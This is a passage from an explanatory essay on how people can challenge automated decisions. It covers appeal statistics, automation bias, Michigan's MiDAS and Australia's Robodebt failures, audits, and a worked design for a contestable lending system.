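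Users can then go to an independent body, but very few do. Maynard counts about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, took 65 days on average to decide a case, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the disputed content. In 72% of its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the user won by default. Including those defaults, users won 88% of the time.

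A default win may be worth little to the user, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. The centre lacks consistent data on whether platforms follow them. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but was able to examine the content in fewer than 150. A user can therefore win by default and still be locked out, with no independent review of whether the suspension was justified.

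### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers correctly reverse 80 of those refusals and correctly uphold the other 20. The reversal rate is 80%, but the lender's error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because nobody reviewed the other 900 refusals. The lender made 80 mistakes if all 900 were correct and 980 if all were wrong. On the same assumptions, the Medicare Advantage figures are consistent with any error rate from 9% to 98%.

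People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 80%. But some of them don't know their case is strong, or can't face the paperwork.

Reversals can still prove that a decision-maker is doing worse than it promised. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out how. The authors work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical. Let *D* be the number of decisions, *R* the number of those decisions that the platform reversed, and *ε* the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures. Then:

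share of decisions that were wrong ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D*

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. It has conceded an error rate of 4.7%, so it broke its promise unless it can show that at least 17,000 of the reversals, about 36%, were not real admissions of error. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing who appeals or why, because wrong removals that nobody appeals can only make the count of mistakes too low.

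A low *R* does not show that a platform makes few mistakes, because the platform can reduce *R* by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. Mistakes about groups that seldom appeal also rarely enter the count, so relying on it protects those groups less.

The two numbers must describe the same decisions, and published figures often don't. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems in the reporting of all eight platforms they studied. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, but its entries in the EU's public database show 169.2 million. It also reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, which would mean about 2.4% of the content it flagged was acceptable. At that rate, the larger total would include about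 6.2 million mistakes, but TikTok's complaint figures imply about 7.1 million reversals.

This mismatch does not prove that TikTok overstated its precision, because the reversals may include actions that followed users' reports, or decisions from an earlier period. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely cause of such a result. They also consider such records a defect in themselves, because outsiders can't tell which decisions the published accuracy figure describes.

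### Do reviewers notice a model's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested it in two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with help from an AI system. When the system was wrong, people who recorded their own judgment before seeing its assessment stayed closer to the testimony than people who saw the assessment first. When the system was right, seeing the assessment before judging appeared to help in the first experiment, but the larger second experiment found no significant benefit.

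Showing reviewers how a model works may not help them correct its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the model's internal workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

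A technical fault gave child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some incorrect risk scores. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were more likely to overrule a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them.

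People may also defer to any adviser, human or not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Reviewers may therefore be no more independent when a recommendation comes from a colleague instead of software.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued from the evidence available in 2022 that most people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame front-line staff for its mistakes. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public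 should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

The Allegheny study suggests that Green's first claim is too broad if it means that people never catch errors. His proposed test still holds, because it would require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors before relying on them, and an agency with staff like Allegheny's could do that.

### When review changes nothing

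Reviewers need time to catch wrong decisions. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor can't read a patient's records in that time. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer gets new evidence. An employee who spent an hour on Ana's file would still see two missed payments and confirm the refusal unless they contacted the creditors or looked at evidence from Ana.

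The reviewer must also have the power to act on what they find. Idaho's hearing officers could send a Medicaid budget back but not change it, so they depended on the agency that had made the mistake to fix it.

A reviewer who sees the original score first may look for reasons to agree with it. The experiments on legal judgments support hiding the score until the reviewer has reached a view. That is harder on appeal, because the reviewer knows that the system refused the person. A lender could partly reduce this problem by mixing appeals with new applications, so that reviewers don't know which are which.

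Even a well-organized review can fail. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. Until August 2015 the agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings without an employee reviewing the case. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

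The agency later reviewed its findings from this period:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were false. Even when employees took part, nearly half of the findings were wrong. The table doesn't show how much employees helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases from the software.

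The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) described a series of failed safeguards at Michigan's unemployment agency, and the federal appeals court had to assume at that stage that their account was true. The agency sent notice as questionnaires to online accounts, which many people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. It reversed the burden of proof by treating a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. People then had 30 days to appeal, but some first heard of the finding when the agency took their money.

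The remedy came late and in stages. The agency refunded about $21 million after its review. The refunds did not cover other losses, such as those of people who had gone bankrupt, and Michigan argued that people could not sue it for damages. The state's supreme court ruled against Michigan in July 2022. That October, seven years after the agency stopped issuing fraud findings by software alone, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

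### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt, an Australian welfare system that spread people's yearly incomes evenly over the year, produced false debts on a much larger scale. It compared tax records with the income recipients had reported for each two-week period and treated any mismatch as a possible debt.

A person might earn A$2,000 every two weeks for half a year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the other half. Their total earnings of A$26,000, averaged over the year's 26 two-week periods, come to A$1,000 per period. They therefore appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks while claiming to have no income, and they get a debt notice even though they reported everything correctly.

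Officials had previously compared the same records and investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year themselves. The automated system processed as many as 20,000 a week by leaving the investigation to the recipients.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal. Early letters asked people to confirm their income without explaining that the government would average it, and left out the number of the dedicated helpline. The burden of proof fell on recipients, who had to find payslips that could be several years old. Anyone who couldn't produce them, or never received the letter, got a debt based on their averaged income.

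Review corrected decisions for some individuals but did not stop the scheme. From March 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled that averages did not prove a debt. The government accepted these rulings instead of appealing to a court, where a ruling would have been public and might have bound the government in other cases. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. The government kept using averages until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

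Correcting the wrong debts required a class action. When the court approved the settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the royal commission had uncovered more evidence of what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

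### Should people review only appeals?

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue that it is often better for humans to review only the automated decisions that someone challenges than to review all of them. This costs less and avoids adding human bias and inconsistency to decisions that the software gets right. It also involves the person affected, who may have information that the software lacks. In their example, software that allocates donated kidneys accounts for distance, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where organs take unusually long to arrive.

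Reviewing only appealed decisions corrects more mistakes than checking every case if *a × s* is greater than *q*. Here, *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, *s* is the share of them who win, and *q* is the share of mistakes that staff would catch by checking every case.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 people. If staff check every refusal but mostly defer to the software, they might catch 30 mistakes. If staff review only appeals, and 20 of the 100 appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 16 mistakes. Staff have far fewer files to read this way, and if 40 of the 100 appeal with the same success rate, appeals correct 32.

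The main objection is that people who suffer most from a wrong decision may be least able to appeal. Suppose 40% of the applicants a lender wrongly refuses in a rich district appeal, compared with 5% in a poor one. If 80% of appeals succeed in both, they correct 32% of the mistakes in the rich district and 4% in the poor one. Cohen and colleagues also hope appeals will reveal facts the software should have considered, but a lender that improved its model this way would learn mostly about the rich district.

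Whether people appeal may depend more on having help than on how badly off they are. In Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals treat some of the sickest patients, yet 36% of refusals for them led to an appeal, compared with 11.5% of refusals overall. A likely reason is that hospitals can appeal on a patient's behalf and have staff who know how. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) similarly found, through interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, that people's capacity to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties.

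Cohen and colleagues suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, and perhaps a payment for people who win their appeals. They also mention fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. Those measures would save money, but they would deter the people the assistants are meant to help. Platforms already penalize clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for such complaints in half a year, over 90% of them at YouTube.

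Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal is reasonable if people reliably learn of the decision, can get help and can wait without serious hardship. It is a poor choice for cutting off subsistence benefits, where *Goldberg* requires a chance to be heard before the benefits stop. It would not have protected Michigan's claimants, many of whom did not know there was anything to appeal.

Yurrita Semperena also found in an online study that a chance to appeal makes a process seem fairer. This benefits the people affected, but it supports Green's warning, because a firm could gain trust by offering appeals that hardly anyone uses. Firms should therefore have to publish how many people appeal and how many win.

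### Mistakes that individual appeals miss

Some mistakes become visible only when someone looks at many cases together. Cohen and colleagues give the example of hospital software that used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of their medical need. Black patients' care had tended to cost less at the same level of need, so the software recommended less help for them. A reviewer would not see this in one patient's file but might notice the pattern across hundreds. Cohen and colleagues suggest sending appeals about the same software to one specialist team, or combining similar appeals as courts do in a class action.

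Class actions also help people who never complained. In Australia, tribunal rulings cancelled debts one at a time, while the class action covered hundreds of thousands of people. The class action also gave the government a reason to settle the legal question it had avoided by not appealing those rulings. In Michigan's food assistance program, the class action *Barry* protected about 20,000 people, most of whom had not sued.

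Class actions are slow and depend on lawyers. They also require a common mistake, such as averaging or warrant matching, which the error involving Ana's namesake is not. Contracts that require private arbitration can rule out class actions against firms. Regulators can act without a plaintiff, but the money may not reach the people harmed, as with the Dutch fine on Uber.

Audits find mistakes without waiting for anyone to complain. The HHS inspector general's report on nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, compared 19 insurers. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that patients appealed. A patient with a single refusal letter could not have known that. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the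 type of care and the contractor.

An audit based on appeals misses people who don't appeal, so a decision-maker should also check a random sample of refusals. If reviewers examined 400 at random and found 60 wrong, the error rate would be about 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Based on appeals alone, the error rate in the lender example could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

*Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights group NELP, describes how the U.S. government uses a program called Denied Claims Accuracy to check whether states deny unemployment claims correctly. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states deadlines for completing the 2025 samples of paid and denied claims.

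Auditing a sample of decisions finds errors only if the auditors can recognise them. Auditors who read the same file as the software would approve the decision to refuse Ana. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that auditors trained on the same rules as the system may share its misreadings. Auditors therefore need to contact some of the people in the sample and verify the facts with outside sources.

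An audit also helps only the people in the sample unless the decision-maker has to act on the results. If 60 of 400 sampled refusals are wrong and the lender refused 10,000 people, about 1,500 refusals are wrong, but the audit has identified only 60. To find the rest, the lender would have to reopen the other files, as Michigan's agency eventually did.

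## How can a system be built so that its decisions can be challenged?

A refusal is much easier to challenge if the lender prepared for challenges before it refused anyone. Suppose Ana's lender did this, and she has just scored 0 because of two payments missed by someone else with her name.

### From refusal to approval

When the system refuses Ana, it stores everything the lender would need to repeat the decision.

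| Item | Stored record |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Income $40,000, missed payments 2, years in job 1, debt $20,000 |
| Sources | Ana's application for income and job, Northfield's report for the rest |
| Model | Version 7, with its four weights |
| Threshold | 10 |
| Result | Score 0, refused on March 2 |

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) recommends storing the model's state, inputs and decision rules for each outcome, and suggests that even an internal log could be a huge improvement. If the lender raises its threshold to 13 in April, the updated system would refuse Ana even with a clean payment history, so only the stored version can show that she qualified in March.

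The software that calculated the score also produces the notice, so the reasons come from the rule that the lender applied. It reruns the decision without the entries Ana might dispute and reports the results:

> We refused your application because your score was 0 and we require 10. Northfield Credit Reports told us about two missed payments, which lowered your score by 12 points:
>
> - Hill Street Furniture, $180, due May 1
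> - Hill Street Furniture, $180, due June 1
>
> If neither entry is yours, your score is 12 and you qualify. If only one is yours, your score is 6, which is still too low. You can dispute these entries for free online, by phone or at a branch.

A model with hundreds of features would need a shorter selection, such as the entries from outside sources whose correction would reverse the decision. Instructions for appealing matter as much as the reasons. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) cites a survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some who had not appealed did not know how, and some who had appealed complained that the platform gave them no instructions.

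The notice leads to a page where Ana can see every input and its source. She marks both missed payments as "not mine". Her claim appears beside the original entries without overwriting them, because a lender can't let applicants rewrite their own credit histories. She can also give a helper access. *Humans in the contestability loop* found that social counselors wanted information about procedure and a way to explore a model's predictions interactively. They also wanted short explanations that were sensitive to how clients might feel.

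The page lets Ana run the stored model with only the disputed entries changed, which leaves little room for gaming. The two results she needs are already in the notice, but the page would help if her file contained another mistake. If her debt were also listed as $10,000 too high, correcting that and one missed payment would bring her score to 9, still one point short.

Ana then uploads the creditor's letter, which has someone else's date of birth on it. The letter shows what Huang and Grote call "a serious possibility of error", which is enough for a review. The lender then asks the creditor for the date of birth and address behind both entries. Ana might not be able to get these herself, because the creditor has good reason not to discuss a stranger's account with her. The page also has space for facts the model has no field for, such as a relative's offer to guarantee the loan.

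An agency about to stop a benefit, or a platform about to close an account, can easily suspend the decision during a review by continuing payments or access. A lender can't suspend a loan refusal without lending the money, but it can keep the application open at the March interest rate and avoid telling other firms about the refusal.

The case goes to a reviewer who did not work on the original decision and can approve the loan. The reviewer sees the stored record, Ana's claim and the creditor's reply, but not the score until they have decided whose payments these are. Rerunning the model on the original file would only produce 0 again. The creditor's records show another person's date of birth and address for both entries, so the reviewer removes them and runs version 7:

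16 − 0 + 2 − 6 = 12

The lender approves the loan. Its letter should state what the reviewer found, the evidence for it, and why the result changed. Lyons and colleagues list the same elements for a statement of reasons in Australian administrative law. Two sentences are enough here: "The creditor's records show that neither missed payment is yours. Without them you score 12, which is above our threshold of 10."

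The mistake still exists in other firms' records, so the lender tells Northfield and the creditor, and Northfield tells the other firms that received the report. If only the lender corrects its copy, Ana may have to repeat the process with the next lender, and the creditor's next monthly update could put the entries back. The lender also corrects any data it has saved for training a new model. Northfield should then look for other people whose records it matched by name alone, including the namesake, whose file may be missing two payments.

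### Four proposals for contestable systems

Researchers have proposed several ways to design systems whose decisions can be challenged, but they don't all mean the same thing by "contestable". *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) argues that explainability and contestability each mean different things in technical, legal and organizational settings, which makes both hard to implement.

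Alfrink and colleagues offer the broadest proposal. They reviewed the literature and derived five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. They add six practices for the organization, from assessing harms before development to third-party oversight after launch. One suggested safeguard is a second automated system that checks the first and sends disagreements to a person. This would not catch Ana's case if both systems relied on Northfield's report. The framework also covers groups, and includes publicizing appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

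The framework lists what a designer should provide but gives no procedure for deciding a dispute. Alfrink's team did not validate it in practice. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), the team later applied it to a speculative design for city camera cars and used the design to explore the obstacles with civil servants. The obstacles included limited staff capacity and resources.

Algocate, which Henin and Le Métayer presented in 2021, provides a procedure for arguing over whether a decision complies with a norm, a standard that exists independently of the model. A lender could not defend refusing Ana credit just by showing how the model reached that result. It would have to cite a norm, such as "refuse applicants who recently missed two payments", and show that it applied to her. Ana would answer that the norm covers only an applicant's own payments. Henin and Le Métayer built a proof of concept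 for credit decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the framework hard to implement because it needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. For example, someone would have to decide in advance whether a creditor's letter outweighs a credit report.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) propose a more general structure in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. The system needs a model, a way to explain it and a way to redress mistakes. The challenger needs a way to produce grounds for a challenge, and both sides need a way to interact. In the paper's example, a lender's rules approve only applicants with continuous employment and count any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal, to the way the rules led to it, or to the rules themselves. An explanation that only listed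 "career breaks" would not show that the lender makes no exception for parental leave. Redress could mean adding that exception, which would also help later applicants.

Computational argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Ana's dispute might contain four:

1. The lender should refuse Ana because she missed two payments.
2. The payments belong to someone else. (Attacks 1.)
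3. The creditor's records carry Ana's name. (Attacks 2.)
4. The date of birth in those records is not Ana's. (Attacks 3.)

Under one standard method, the software accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats these steps with the arguments that remain. It accepts argument 4, rejects 3, accepts 2 and rejects 1, so the refusal fails. If the lender proved that the creditor had mistyped Ana's date of birth, the result would reverse. The software can work out what follows from each new argument, but a person still has to judge whether the evidence behind it is genuine.

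Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to the input data as trivial because they don't require any change to the model. Ana's case was entirely a challenge to input data, yet resolving it took a creditor, a credit agency and a reviewer. They also acknowledge that combining the separate techniques into a complete system would take considerable engineering. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea, in which people contest decisions through a formal dialogue with artificial agents.

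In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) try to measure how contestable a system is. Their formal definition covers whether every explanation gives each affected person a possible way to challenge the decision, and whether each person could succeed in at least one case. It also includes the success rate of whoever succeeds least often, so a system can't get full credit for appeals that work only for well-resourced people. That rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a very accurate system would also reject most challenges.

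For practical use they propose a simpler score based on a questionnaire:

score = sum over eight properties of weight × (points awarded / maximum points)

The score that Moreira and colleagues use gives weights to eight properties. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to challenges, traceability and built-in safeguards get 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and quality of explanations 0.07 each. They apply the score to a bank that explains refusals with LIME, takes more than 30 days to handle many appeals and doesn't learn from them. They report a score of 0.44 for the bank, but the values for the eight properties add up to 0.51. They report 0.62 and 0.85 for the improved versions of the bank's system, but those values add up to 0.80 and 0.96.

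The weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A bank that never corrects a decision gets no points for adaptivity and loses one of the ten points for ease of contestation, yet it could still score about 0.89. If only its own staff can see the stored records, it loses another 0.012. A regulator that relied on the score could therefore approve a system that explains its decisions very well but never changes them. The authors scored their own case studies and acknowledge that the method relies on subjective judgments.

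| Proposal | What it formalizes | What it needs | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfrink and colleagues | Nothing mathematical; a list of features and practices | Records, staff and outside oversight | A speculative design explored with civil servants |
| Algocate | Arguments about whether a decision meets a norm | Complete norms and a ranking of arguments | A proof of concept for credit |
| Leofante and colleagues | Explanation, grounds, redress and interaction | Arguments extracted from the model and the challenger | No complete system |
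| Moreira and colleagues | A definition and a score from 0 to 1 | A questionnaire and user ratings of explanations | Three case studies scored by the authors |

None of the four has evidence from real disputes that it helps people overturn wrong decisions. A lender could build most of Ana's process without them, using a database and a trained reviewer. The formal methods would be more useful where people dispute what a rule means, as with parental leave.

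### What people ask for

The fullest evidence about what decision subjects want comes from the holiday-rental interviews in Yurrita Semperena's dissertation. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the interviews in detail. The 21 participants had all rented out their homes for short stays. Each read a fictional letter that accused them of renting illegally and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750. They then saw information about a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

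All 21 first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. A list of features with numbers did not satisfy them, and one said, "Don't give me these numbers." They wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and to see the evidence that they had broken it. What else they wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. Each row of the table adds to the one above.

| Knowledge of AI | Information they could use | What they would challenge |
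|---|---|---|
| Low | The reason for the decision | The result, the lack of proof, the policy behind it and the legality of using AI |
| Medium, or high without experience of AI fairness | The data | Bias, discrimination and privacy |
| High, with experience of AI fairness | The model and its development | The choice and weight of features, robustness and faulty development |

Even people who knew little about AI might challenge more than the result, but most wanted to clear up their own case first. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the property and would struggle to prove it. They thought a group could challenge the system more effectively because it could compare cases, find repeated errors and attract media attention.

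The interviews suggest some additions to Ana's process. Many participants wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. Some wanted compensation for the time they would spend correcting the agency's mistake, and one proposed that officials contact people to check the facts before issuing a warning. A lender could do the same by showing Ana the two entries before refusing her, and she would then not need to appeal.

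The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and were reacting to an imaginary accusation. Some said they would not normally have read the information sheet, but reading it led some of them to raise concerns about the system. People facing a real penalty might read more, or might just pay. In Yurrita Semperena's online study, both explanations and appeals made decisions seem fairer. The study found no such effect for human oversight, but a later study found a benefit from human intervention.

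### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government matches its safeguards for automated decisions to how much those decisions could affect people. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result.

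| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Departments must also explain decisions and tell people what recourse is available, but the directive does not create an appeal where the law provides none. The level is assigned to the system as a whole, so it can be wrong for an individual. For example, a delay that is a nuisance to most applicants may leave one homeless. A human decision at Levels III and IV would not help someone like Ana if the official relied on the same file.

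Compliance appears patchy. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. At that time, the government had published fewer than 30 assessments. Many of the tools probably didn't need one, since some made no decisions about people and the directive exempted systems that predated April 2020. Outsiders still can't easily tell which of the remaining tools should have been assessed.

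### Cost, delay and privacy

The cost of reviews depends on how many people ask for them. Suppose a lender spends $20 on each decision by an employee and $1 on each automated one, so automation saves $19 per decision. If a review costs $100 and 5% of applicants request one, reviews cost $5 per application. If 19% request one, reviews cancel the savings. The lender could reduce the cost by making appeals harder, but it would also lose information about its mistakes. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. If Ana's case leads Northfield to stop matching people by name alone, the change prevents many later disputes.

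Delay matters most when a decision takes away something a person already has. Suppose an agency reverses 40% of challenged benefit cuts. Suppose also that each week of wrongly stopped payments causes $500 of harm, including late rent and debt, and each week of wrongly continued payments costs the agency $200. Stopping payments during the review has an expected cost of 0.4 × $500, or $200 a week. Continuing them costs 0.6 × $200, or $120, so the agency should continue them. If it reversed only 10% of challenged cuts, stopping payments would cost less, at $50 a week compared with $180. The agency might still have to continue them, because due process can require a hearing before benefits are stopped.

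The stored record creates a privacy risk because it keeps financial or medical details that the decision-maker might otherwise delete. Moreira and colleagues give full marks for keeping logs long enough, such as a year or more. A lender could tie the period to the deadline for challenges, keep records longer only in open cases, and restrict who can read them. Ana's challenge also involves her namesake's date of birth and address, which prove Ana's case. The reviewer needs to see those details, but Ana only needs to know that they don't match hers.

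Some decisions should not be automated even with all these parts in place. A review is no use if the harm happens before anyone can request one, and Alfrink and colleagues say their framework probably does not cover systems that need split-second intervention, such as self-driving cars. Decisions that usually depend on facts that aren't on file are also poorly suited to automation, since most people would then need a review to get a proper decision. The same is true if the agency can't afford enough reviewers. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that an agency might have to stop using an AI system if human oversight doesn't work or people can't get a real hearing.
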